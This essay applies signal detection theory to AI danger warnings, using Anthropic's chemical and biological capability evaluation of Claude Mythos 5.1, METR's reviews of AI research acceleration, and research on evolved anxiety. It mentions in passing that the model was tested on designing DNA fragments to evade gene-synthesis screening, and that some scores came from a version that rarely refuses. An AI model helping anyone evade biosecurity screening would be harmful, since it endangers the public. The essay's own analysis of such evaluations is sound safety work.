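# When a bias toward false alarms is rational for AI danger warnings

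## What is a false-alarm bias, and what counts as an AI danger warning?

A false-alarm bias is a tendency to sound an alarm on weak evidence. A system with this bias often warns of dangers that do not exist, but it misses fewer real ones. Most kitchen smoke detectors have this bias. They go off over burnt toast, but few people would prefer a detector that needed open flames. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice when they test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because the results are seldom clear-cut. So do experts and companies deciding whether to warn the public about AI. Whether the bias is rational depends largely on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless alarm, but also on how often the danger is real and how people react after false alarms.

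### A model close to the line

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most capable language model. Part of the testing assessed whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic calls this level of ability CB-1 and puts stronger safeguards on models that it treats as having reached that level.

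The evidence was mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, far above the experts' average of 0.221. But when it designed DNA fragments to evade screening at gene synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one of the ten pathogens, and even the lower of the two levels of concern requires all ten. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it zero.

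Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and treated the model as if they did. (The summary at the front of the same document is firmer: there the company judges outright that the model has CB-1 capabilities.)

What kind of success or failure this was depends on whether the model has the ability and whether the company issued a warning.

| | The model has the ability | The model lacks the ability |
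|---|---|---|
| **The company treats it as dangerous** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The company does not** | Miss | Correct silence |

Anthropic sounded the alarm, so the outcome is either a hit or a false alarm, and nobody has established which. If it had done nothing, the outcome would have been a miss or a correct silence. The "danger" in the table is the ability itself, not an attack, which may never happen even if the ability is real.

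### The basic vocabulary

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that do. Both depend on the quality of the test and the threshold for setting off the alarm.

A test's quality is called its discriminability, often written d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how far apart the scores of dangerous and safe cases are, relative to the spread within each group. Almost any sensible cutoff will separate the groups when they barely overlap, but every cutoff produces many false alarms or many misses when they overlap heavily. The DNA test seems closer to heavy overlap. Anthropic warns that its automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would never yield a functioning virus, and the company plans to stop using the test.

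The decision threshold is the score, or the probability of danger, above which the alarm sounds. Moving it does not improve the test. If Anthropic had set its threshold for the virology tasks at 0.85 instead of 0.80, the same model would have scored above it on one task and below it on the other. A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more safe ones. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that grades damaged buildings from images, illustrates this tradeoff. With a lower threshold, more of the truly unsafe buildings get an "unsafe" label, but so do more of those that deserved a milder one, even though the evidence has not changed.

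The base rate is the share of examined cases in which the danger is present. It strongly affects a test's predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. Suppose a test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten safe ones. If 10 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, the test produces 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is true. If 300 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the same test produces 270 true alarms and 70 false ones, so about four in five are true.

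A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a warning system for drivers that listens for hazards they cannot see. Its designers set the threshold so that about 1 percent of hazard-free moments would trigger it, and still measured 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. The sample was tiny (the hourly figure comes from about six alarms in six minutes of recordings), but the reason applies generally. When nearly every moment is safe, false alarms in a small share of those moments add up to a large number.

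Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI models. Few models have been at the frontier of ability, and for most of them no one has settled whether they were dangerous in the relevant sense. Anyone who quotes a predictive value for an AI capability test is therefore assuming a base rate, even if they don't say so.

### Three things called bias

People use the word "bias" for three different features of a warning system, and a system can have one without the others.

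One form of false-alarm bias is acting on a danger that is less likely than not. Someone who evacuates a building over a 10 percent chance of a bomb is biased in this sense, and most people would call the decision sensible. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5.1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, a higher level of ability at which a model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. But it still restricted access to the model's abilities in biology research that has both peaceful and military uses. How likely a danger must be to justify action depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed danger.

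A trigger can also be set below the neutral score, which dangerous and safe cases produce equally often and which therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind. If the two groups' scores are equally spread out, the neutral score is midway between the groups. Signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell signals from noise, describes a trigger by its distance from this midpoint.

Setting a trigger below neutral differs from acting on an improbable danger, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve a low threshold. The probability that a model is dangerous depends on the base rate as well as its score. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and the alarm sounds at a score that dangerous models produce ten times as often as safe ones. That trigger is well above neutral, yet a model that just reaches it has only about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose instead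 that nine models in ten are dangerous, and the alarm sounds at a score that safe models produce three times as often as dangerous ones. This trigger is below neutral, but a model at that score still has a 75 percent chance of being dangerous.

The word "conservative" adds to the confusion because it is used in nearly opposite senses. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models should act, a conservative trigger is one set above the midpoint, so the system is slow to act. When Anthropic writes that it has "conservatively treated" its models as having CB-1 capabilities, it means that it was quick to assume the danger.

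In the remaining sense, the bias is in a person's beliefs. They may think the danger is more likely than the evidence shows, for instance by treating a 10 percent chance as 60 percent. This can be hard to distinguish from a low threshold, since both lead to more alarms, true and false. Asking the person for a probability reveals the difference. A well-calibrated official with a low threshold will say "probably nothing, but evacuate", whereas an official with an inflated belief will say that there probably is a bomb.

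A false-alarm bias is a warning threshold that someone has set low, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. It doesn't require an exaggerated belief about the danger, and whether exaggeration could ever be useful is a separate question.

### Two kinds of AI danger warning

The alarm over Mythos 5.1 came from a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. The developer's own staff usually run such tests, sometimes with help from outside specialists. The developer must also respond, and it has normally decided in advance roughly what the response will be. For CB-1, Anthropic's response includes software that screens requests as users make them, limits on who can get exemptions from that screening, rewards for people who find ways around it, and security against theft of the model itself. The general public gets a version called Fable 5.1 with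 the stricter safeguards, while vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1. (The screening software has false alarms of its own when it blocks a harmless question. Those are errors about a single request, whereas the evaluation can be wrong about the whole model.)

With this arrangement, the same company builds the alarm, reads it and pays for the response. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the verdict relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions on chemical and biological risk. The threshold can also be unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's decision that the next model in the series was also below CB-2, but complained that nobody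 outside Anthropic knew how high a result would have changed that decision.

An outside reader can also reach a different verdict from the same evidence. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the company would reach it if AI roughly doubled the pace of its progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's public and private evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was not yet twofold, while METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Independent Assessment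 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

A public warning, by contrast, is a statement by an expert, a company or a member of its staff that a danger exists or is close. Ajeya Cotra gave one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the day after METR published. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its acceleration threshold already. She notes that Anthropic itself had just warned in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Brinsa reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down in September. Employees' warnings can be especially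 informative when they have seen tests or plans that outsiders have not, though outsiders may then struggle to check what they say.

A public warning is addressed to governments, rival companies and voters at once, and no one in particular has to respond. The speaker may leave the response open or ask for something very large. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) responded to the METR findings by pointing out that society could stop the AI companies, or they could choose to stop themselves. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Halting an industry is far more disruptive than adding a filter to one model, so a threshold that suits one of these responses may be wrong for the other.

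The two kinds of warning also prompt each other. In November 2026 a company's internal measurements led to an outside review, which led to public alarms within days. Readers who see only the public alarms may mistake them for independent pieces of evidence, when they are all interpretations of the same measurements.

### Unnecessary, unreasonable and averted

A warning was unnecessary if the danger turned out to be absent, but it may still have been reasonable. It was reasonable if the evidence available at the time, together with the harm that a false alarm or a missed danger would do, justified giving it. People tend to confuse these two judgments and conclude that whoever gave a warning was foolish when nothing bad follows it.

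OpenAI's language model GPT-2 illustrates the difference between a warning that proves wrong and one that was unreasonable. In 2019 the company held back the full model because it was concerned about how people might use a machine that wrote fluent text on demand. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, now calls GPT-2 harmless but considers the concern "highly reasonable" at the time, because OpenAI did not know what it had. That is one commentator's view in hindsight, but the distinction doesn't depend on this case. A forecaster who correctly warns of a 10 percent chance of disaster should expect no disaster nine times out of ten. One such outcome is therefore very little evidence about the forecaster's judgment, and a long record of such warnings would be much better evidence. Similarly, a correct prediction doesn't make a warning reasonable if the forecaster based it on a dream.

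Whether a warning is reasonable also depends on the evidence available when it is made. Once people had used GPT-2 widely without serious harm, anyone repeating the original warning about the same model would have been ignoring evidence that OpenAI did not have in 2019.

Averted disasters are harder to judge, because a successful warning prevents the event that would have proved it right. Anthropic at first withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos, from the public. Mowshowitz argues that open access would have given attackers previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Since the company did not give open access, a casual observer sees only an alarm and then no catastrophe, as with a false alarm.

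The same will be true of Mythos 5.1 if no one ever uses it to build a weapon. The model may have lacked the ability, in which case the alarm was false. It may have had the ability, and the safeguards stopped someone from using it. Or it may have had the ability and nobody tried to use it, in which case the alarm was still a hit, even though the safeguards had nothing to stop. Counting attacks cannot distinguish these explanations, so the people who sounded the alarm cannot simply claim every year without an attack as a success.

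Better evidence comes from examining what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards. Software flaws are relatively easy to check because engineers can confirm that a reported flaw exists and repair it. Biological ability is harder to establish because no one can responsibly run the final test. Developers can still measure how much a model helps volunteers with parts of the work, and they can test versions that rarely refuse. Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 scores from such a version. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, the previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though the company judged that it had not reached CB-2.

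## When do unequal costs justify a low threshold?

A low threshold makes sense when a miss is worse than a false alarm by enough to outweigh the rarity of the danger. The lower the base rate, the worse a miss must be relative to a false alarm. How far to lower the threshold then depends on the quality of the test. The simplest case ignores the test and starts from a given probability of danger.

### The break-even probability

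Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, take Aesop's shepherd boy as their example. Two or three times he calls the villagers out to a wolf that isn't there, and when a wolf does come they stay at home. Suppose that running to the hillside costs the villagers C in lost work, whether or not they find a wolf, and that a wolf left alone costs them L in sheep. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying silent costs pL on average, while crying wolf costs C. The boy should therefore cry wolf when

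p > C / L

Roulston and Smith put the cost of responding to a warning (C) at $60, for six villagers working an hour at $10 each, and the loss from an unanswered attack (L) at $600, for three sheep at $200 each. The break-even probability is therefore 10 percent. If the boy warned whenever the chance of a wolf reached 10 percent, as many as nine in ten of his warnings could be false, even though each was worth giving. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when about two in three of his warnings had been false.

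Medicine has the same rule. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without being certain. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses similar arithmetic to explain why running from a noise can make sense even when it probably isn't a lion.

The shepherd's version assumes that responding costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and that it prevents all of the harm. A more general version gives each of the four outcomes its own cost. Acting is then better than waiting when p, multiplied by the extra cost of a miss over a hit, exceeds (1 − p), multiplied by the extra cost of a false alarm over correct silence. The first of these extra costs divided by the second is the cost ratio, R, and the rule becomes

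p > 1 / (1 + R)

For the villagers, R is 9 rather than 10 because they lose $60 of work even when the wolf is real. A miss therefore costs them $540 more than a hit, and a false alarm costs $60 more than correct silence. The break-even probability is still 1 in 10. If R were 100, it would be just under 1 percent.

These costs are averages. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who cycles to work on a wet day and may meet either light or heavy rain. The cost of missing a dangerous AI model also varies, but over a far wider range. A miss does little harm if nobody misuses the model, and enormous harm if somebody uses it to start an epidemic. The formula uses the average over both possibilities, which already includes the chance that no attack happens. Someone who thinks the very worst outcomes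 deserve more than their proportional weight can raise the cost ratio and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

### From a probability to a test score

Before using the break-even rule, someone has to convert an evaluation's score into a probability, which they can do with signal detection theory. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021). Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. David Green and John Swets developed them into a general theory of how people detect sounds and other stimuli, which they set out in a 1966 book.

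The theory's great advantage was that it let researchers measure discriminability and the decision threshold separately, whereas a count of right answers mixes the two. Swets later argued that the same separation would help anyone who makes repeated yes-or-no judgments from ambiguous evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to cancer scans, cracks in aircraft wings and predictions of violence, and credits the formula for the best threshold to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

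The formula uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times as often dangerous cases produce that score as safe ones do. It also uses the prior odds of safety, which are the number of safe cases for each dangerous one. With a base rate of 5 percent, these odds are 19 to 1. After the test, the odds of danger are the likelihood ratio divided by the prior odds of safety. The break-even rule, written in odds, requires them to exceed 1/R. The alarm should therefore sound when

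likelihood ratio > prior odds of safety / cost ratio

An example from breast cancer screening shows why this works. Swets and colleagues imagine a strict threshold that finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women, and a lenient one that finds 95 and wrongly flags 50. The lenient threshold finds 15 more cancers per 100 women with the disease and wrongly flags 30 more per 100 without it. If healthy women outnumber those with cancer by 19 to 1, that is 570 more false alarms for 15 more cancers found, or 38 for each. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule gives the same answer, because the extra women flagged have an average likelihood ratio of 15/30, or one half, and 19 divided by one half is 38.

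To get an actual score, one has to assume something about how the scores vary. The usual assumption is that safe cases follow a normal curve with its peak at 0, and dangerous cases follow a curve of the same width with its peak at d′, where the units are standard deviations. The likelihood ratio at a score x is then e raised to the power (d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to the critical likelihood ratio and taking logarithms gives

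threshold = d′/2 + ln(prior odds of safety / cost ratio) / d′

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses an equivalent formula to analyse AI regulation. The first term, d′/2, is the neutral score midway between the two curves. The second term moves the threshold up or down from there. Because of the logarithm, raising the cost ratio from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold as much as raising it from 100 to 1,000. A rough figure for the cost ratio is therefore often good enough. With a d′ of 1.5, for example, doubling the ratio lowers the threshold by less than half a standard deviation.

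The assumption of equal widths matters because if scores vary much more among dangerous cases than safe ones, an extremely low score can also be a sign of danger, and no single cutoff will be ideal.

### One example at two cost ratios

Suppose a developer could test 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, with a test whose d′ is 1.5, and that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, in the sense defined above. These numbers are invented, and no developer has close to 1,000 frontier models to test. The prior odds of safety are 950 to 50, or 19. Dividing 19 by the cost ratio of 100 gives 0.19, whose natural logarithm is −1.66. Dividing that by 1.5 gives −1.11, and adding the midpoint, 0.75, puts the threshold at about −0.36.

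This threshold is below the average score of a safe model, so most safe models set off the alarm. The developer catches about 48 of the 50 dangerous models but also treats about 608 of the 950 safe ones as dangerous, so only 7 percent of the alarms are true.

If a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the same steps give a threshold of about 1.18. At that threshold, the developer catches 31 dangerous models, misses 19 and raises 113 false alarms, so about 22 percent of the alarms are true.

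| Cost ratio | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 63% | 12% | 22% |
| 19 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | −0.36 | 97% | 64% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.18 to −0.36 catches about 17 more dangerous models and produces about 494 more false alarms, or 29 for each extra hit. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only 10 times as bad.

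The 7 percent figure understates the lower threshold's value, because much of that value comes from the models that do not set it off. About 344 models stay below −0.36, and fewer than two of them are dangerous. A model that passes has roughly a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 5 percent before the test. With the threshold at 1.18, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance.

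### When the trigger falls below neutral

The threshold drops below the neutral score only when the cost ratio exceeds the prior odds of safety, because the logarithm in the formula is then negative. In the example, those odds are 19 to 1, so even if a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should still require a score that points somewhat towards danger before sounding the alarm.

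A model with a neutral score has the same 5 percent chance of being dangerous as an untested one, so the developer should make the same decision about the alarm in both cases. At a cost ratio of 100, the break-even probability is about 1 percent, well below 5 percent, so the developer should treat every model as dangerous until a test gives some reassurance. At a cost ratio of 10, the break-even probability is about 9 percent, so the developer should treat models as safe until a test gives some cause for concern.

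When the danger is rare, a miss has to be far worse than a false alarm to justify a threshold below neutral. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, it has to be more than 999 times as bad. Swets and colleagues make the same point about cracks in aircraft wings. Cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms, although weighing lives against dollars seems to favour declaring a crack on slight evidence.

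A high share of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of whether someone has set the trigger low. In the example, 78 percent of alarms are false at a cost ratio of 10, with the trigger above neutral. Swets and colleagues cite estimates for HIV screening at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees carry the virus. Even after an employee tests positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive one, the chance of infection is only 13 percent, so about six in seven of these diagnoses would be false.

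A detector can also be useful despite a huge number of false alarms. The same authors report an estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would notice 95 percent of bombs and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless bags. Because bombs are so rare, it would raise about 5 million false alarms for each real one. Whether that is absurd depends on how airports respond to each alarm. If someone opens the bag, which might cost $10, airports would spend $50 million for each bomb they found, and that may be worth spending to avoid losing an airliner full of people. If they clear the terminal, which might cost $100,000, they would spend $500 billion for each bomb.

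### What a better test buys

A better test can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the developer's test had a d′ of 3 instead of 1.5, the best threshold at a cost ratio of 100 would be about 0.95, still below the test's neutral threshold of 1.5. The hit rate would rise slightly, to 98 percent, while the false-alarm rate would fall from 64 to 17 percent. About 23 percent of alarms would be true, up from 7 percent.

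If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 100, treating all 1,000 models as dangerous without testing any causes 950 units of harm. Using the weaker test reduces the total to about 766, only a fifth less, while using the better test reduces it to about 263. When misses are this much more harmful than false alarms, a mediocre test is only modestly better than treating every model as dangerous, and most of what a developer could gain would come from improving the test.

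Tests as good as that are uncommon. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) collects published values of d′ for comparison with airport screening: 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces and 2.0 for a common blood test for prostate cancer. Most polygraph values lie between 1.5 and 2.3, and according to the paper, values of 3 or more are rare. No one can place AI capability evaluations on this scale yet, because calculating d′ requires a set of models known to be dangerous and another known to be safe.

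A worse test pushes the best threshold towards an extreme, and the costs determine which one. Suppose d′ is only 0.5. At a cost ratio of 100, the best threshold is so low that about 99.9 percent of safe models set off the alarm. At a cost ratio of 10, it is so high that the developer catches only 15 percent of the dangerous ones. In both cases the developer does nearly what they would have done without the test. People who argue that developers should assume the worst because capability tests are poor are therefore right, on this model, only if the cost ratio exceeds the prior odds of safety. If the ratio is lower than those odds, a poor test is a reason to disregard most alarms.

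### The costs that a threshold implies

Many people who set thresholds would rather not say how many false alarms a miss is worth. Swets and colleagues note that no court has given a number for how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns out to be violent. But any consistent threshold implies a number. Rearranging the threshold rule shows that this implied cost ratio is the prior odds of safety divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

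Blood tests for HIV show how strange the cost ratio implied by a cutoff can be. Manufacturers chose the cutoffs when laboratories used the tests on donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. One widely used test had its cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 0.40. Among low-risk blood donors, about 0.03% of whom carried the virus, that cutoff was right only if a miss was about 8,300 times as bad as a false alarm. Among visitors to methadone clinics, about 45% of whom carried it, the same cutoff implied a ratio of about 3. A ratio of 8,300 may be reasonable for donated blood, since a false alarm wastes a pint and a miss can infect a patient, but it is much harder to defend when a false alarm means telling a healthy person that they have HIV.

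A regulator might try to avoid weighing misses against false alarms by capping the false-alarm rate, for example at the 5 percent conventional in statistical tests. In the running example, this cap puts the threshold at 1.64, so the developer catches only 44 percent of the dangerous models. That threshold is the right choice if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm. Few people who worry about AI-assisted pandemics would accept that ratio, but they might well accept a 5 percent cap without noticing that it implies the ratio.

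When nobody sets a threshold, each person reading the test will use their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using electrical currents. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates, meaning the share of sound specimens they called cracked, ranged from zero to almost 100 percent.

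It isn't always possible to calculate the cost ratio a threshold implies. Anthropic's cutoff on its virology tasks must imply one, but no one can work it out without knowing the base rate of dangerous models and how often dangerous and safe models reach that score.

### Responses that avert only part of the harm

The L in the shepherd's rule is the harm that the response would avert, which equals the whole loss only if the response works completely. Suppose the villagers arrive in time to save only one of the three sheep. Their run still costs $60 but saves only $200, so the break-even probability rises from 10 to 30 percent. If the run saved less than $60 worth of sheep, it wouldn't be worth making even if the boy were certain there was a wolf.

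In the general formula, the cost of a hit includes any harm that the response fails to avert. This harm brings the cost of a hit closer to that of a miss, which lowers the cost ratio. Suppose that responding costs 1 and that a dangerous model left alone does 101 units of harm. If the response averts all of the harm, the cost ratio is 100, as before. If it averts only a tenth, it saves 10.1 units and costs 1, so the ratio is 9.1. The developer's best threshold then rises from −0.36 to about 1.24, well above neutral, even though the danger is unchanged.

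Anyone who argues for a low threshold because a catastrophe would be large also has to say how much of the harm the response would prevent. Safeguards on one company's model may prevent most of the harm if no comparable model exists, but very little if a rival is about to release an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Guessing the odds wrong

All these calculations take the base rate as given, but for dangerous AI models it is a guess. Peter Barnett, in *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, simulated what happens when the guess is badly wrong. In his model, a disaster costs D, and preparing for it costs T and prevents it entirely. The warning signs follow two normal curves with a d′ of 2. Barnett varied D from 1 to 100,000 times T, and the true odds of disaster from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. For each combination, he compared the best threshold with the one a decision-maker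 would choose after overestimating or underestimating the odds by a factor of 20.

Underestimating the odds of a disaster could be much worse than overestimating them. Losses were greatest when the disaster was very unlikely but would be very bad if it happened, which is how many people think of AI catastrophe. This may seem to justify assuming the odds are high when in doubt.

But the result depends on the range of costs that Barnett chose, as the same experiment on the running example shows. A developer who overestimates the odds by a factor of 20 thinks that about half of all models are dangerous, and one who underestimates them by the same factor thinks that about 1 in 380 is. The table gives the extra cost of each misestimate per 1,000 models, with the cost of one false alarm set to 1.

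| Cost ratio | Extra cost of overestimating | Extra cost of underestimating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 459 | 177 |
| 19 | 421 | 421 |
| 100 | 176 | 2,060 |

At a cost ratio of 100, underestimating the danger is about twelve times as bad as overestimating it, in line with Barnett's finding. At 19, the two mistakes are equally bad, and at 10 overestimating is worse. The reversal happens where the trigger crosses neutral, and for the same reason. If the right policy is to treat untested models as dangerous, someone who exaggerates the danger only does a little more of what they should already be doing, while someone who underrates it may abandon the policy. If the right policy is to treat untested models as safe, exaggerating the danger is the mistake that can lead someone to abandon it.

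Barnett's simulation includes cases of the second kind, but they have little effect on the overall result because the model limits the cost of a false alarm. Overreacting to a safe case never costs more than T, the cost of one unnecessary preparation, while failing to prepare for a real disaster can cost up to 100,000 times as much. Preparing also never costs more than the disaster itself. These assumptions are fair for a sprinkler system, Barnett's own example, but less secure if the response is to halt an industry or if people start to ignore true alarms after many false ones.

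## What does research on evolved anxiety show?

An animal that hears a noise in the grass may be eaten if it waits for better evidence, so natural selection has adjusted how readily animals become alarmed. Researchers in evolutionary medicine use this to explain why people so often feel anxious when nothing is wrong. Their work gives good reason to expect many false alarms from a healthy alarm system, but it is a much weaker guide to whether any particular fear, including fear of AI, is set at the right level.

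### The smoke detector principle

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, asks when an animal should run from a noise that a lion might have made. In his example, running uses 100 calories and completely prevents an attack that would do harm equivalent to 10,000 calories. By the break-even rule, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100 / 10,000, or 1 percent. An animal that follows this rule will often run when there is no lion, which is why Nesse compares its response to a smoke detector.

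Nesse applies the same reasoning to pain, coughing, vomiting, inflammation and panic attacks. These responses do little harm compared with the harm they can prevent, so a body that regulates them well will still produce them when they aren't needed. This also helps explain why it is usually safe, but occasionally fatal, for doctors to suppress a cough or a fever.

The principle applies only when the response does little harm, missing a real danger does a lot, and the danger is uncertain. *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, an earlier and more mathematical paper by Nesse, gives cases where it doesn't hold. A fever can cause seizures above a certain temperature, so the body does better to err towards too little fever. Small losses can also add up. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below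 1 in 100,000. Nesse suspects that the lost parking is worth far more than the easier access.

### How many of the alarms are false

Nesse also writes that 99 percent of the responses in the lion example will be false alarms. That figure is a maximum, which applies only if every noise the animal runs from is exactly at the threshold. The animal also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to come from lions. Suppose it hears 100 rustles, each with a 1 percent chance of being a lion, and 100 growls, each with a 50 percent chance. It runs from all 200, and on average 149 of those flights, or about 75 percent, are false alarms.

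Nesse is more careful in the earlier paper. He assumes that an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as fleeing, and says that 999 in 1,000 flights will be false alarms "at this response threshold". He then uses the normal curves of signal detection theory to calculate the share of all responses that would be false alarms under several assumptions.

| Cost of an unanswered attack, relative to fleeing | Share of cues that come from real danger | d′ | Share of responses that are false |
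|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 65% |

In the second row, the animal flees from more than 99 percent of harmless noises, but only half of its flights are false alarms because predators make half of the noises.

The last row contains an error. Nesse's figure of 65 percent is correct only if doubling d′ cuts the false-alarm rate to about 21 percent of harmless noises, but he writes that the rate stays at about 91 percent and that the doubling improves matters only a little. Sharper hearing would spare the animal more than three-quarters of its needless flights, which fits the earlier finding that a better test helps a great deal when misses are very harmful.

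All of these percentages are illustrations. Nesse looked for measurements of how dangerous and harmless cues overlap in any biological defence, and found none.

### What happens to people with too little anxiety

If the principle is right, people with less sensitive alarms should come to more harm. The clearest evidence comes from people born unable to feel pain. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) reports that they accumulate damage to their skin and joints, partly because no pain prompts them to shift position and relieve pressure, and that they die early.

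*Fear and Fitness* (Marks and Nesse, 1994) raised the possibility that too little anxiety is a disorder in its own right. It is harder to study than excessive anxiety because people who have it don't ask for treatment. Clinics see patients whose anxiety is triggered too often, while people with too little are more likely to appear in accident statistics.

*The risks of unconcern* (Ristvedt, 2024) reports how many of 4,070 British people born in one week of March 1946 died in accidents before they were 25. When they were 13, their teachers had judged whether each child was anxious "not at all", "somewhat" or "very".

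| | Not at all anxious | Somewhat or very anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | 15 of 1,249 | 1 of 870 |
| Girls | 1 of 973 | 1 of 978 |

Overall, the calm children died in accidents at 5.9 times the rate of the others. But only 18 children died in accidents, two of them from the more anxious group, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 25.5. When teachers judged the same children at 15, the ratio was only 1.8. More than half of the children were rated "not at all anxious", so the calm group was not unusually fearless. Accidents that needed hospital treatment were far more common, but the gap was small, at about 11.6 a year per 100 calm boys and 10.3 per 100 other boys. Girls showed no clear difference on either measure.

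Ristvedt's own research concerns people who were slow to suspect cancer. Among 69 patients with rectal cancer, the third who scored lowest on a scale of harm avoidance took a median of 30 weeks to realise that their symptoms might be serious, compared with 9 and 12 weeks for the middle and highest thirds. Scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire showed no such link in the same patients. In a later study, men with low anxiety took 17 weeks and more anxious men took 2, but women with low anxiety took 9 weeks and more anxious women took 26. All of these patients estimated the delay from memory after their diagnosis.

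Much larger studies count deaths from every cause. In *Levels of anxiety and depression as predictors of mortality*, Mykletun, Bjerkeset and colleagues (2009) followed 61,349 adults in a Norwegian county for an average of 4.4 years, during which 2,309 died. They compared people at both ends of a 21-point anxiety scale with those who scored 5 or 6.

| Anxiety score | Extra odds of dying, adjusted for age and sex | Extra odds of dying, adjusted for health and habits too |
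|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 14% | 27% |
| 7–21 | 25% | 7% (could be chance) |

People with moderate anxiety did best whether or not researchers adjusted for illness, but the adjustment changes which extreme looks worse. It is hard to say whether adjusting is right. Researchers should adjust if illness makes people anxious, but if anxiety makes people ill, adjusting hides some of the harm anxiety does.

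Gale, Čukić and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Higher Neuroticism Protective Against Death?*, ran into the same difficulty in a study of 321,456 people in Britain. Neuroticism is a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 6 percent more likely to die during the study after adjustment for age and sex, but 8 percent less likely after further adjustments, especially for how healthy they felt. The lower risk applied to deaths from cancer, heart disease and lung disease, but not to deaths from external causes such as accidents, where an alarm against physical danger ought to help most.

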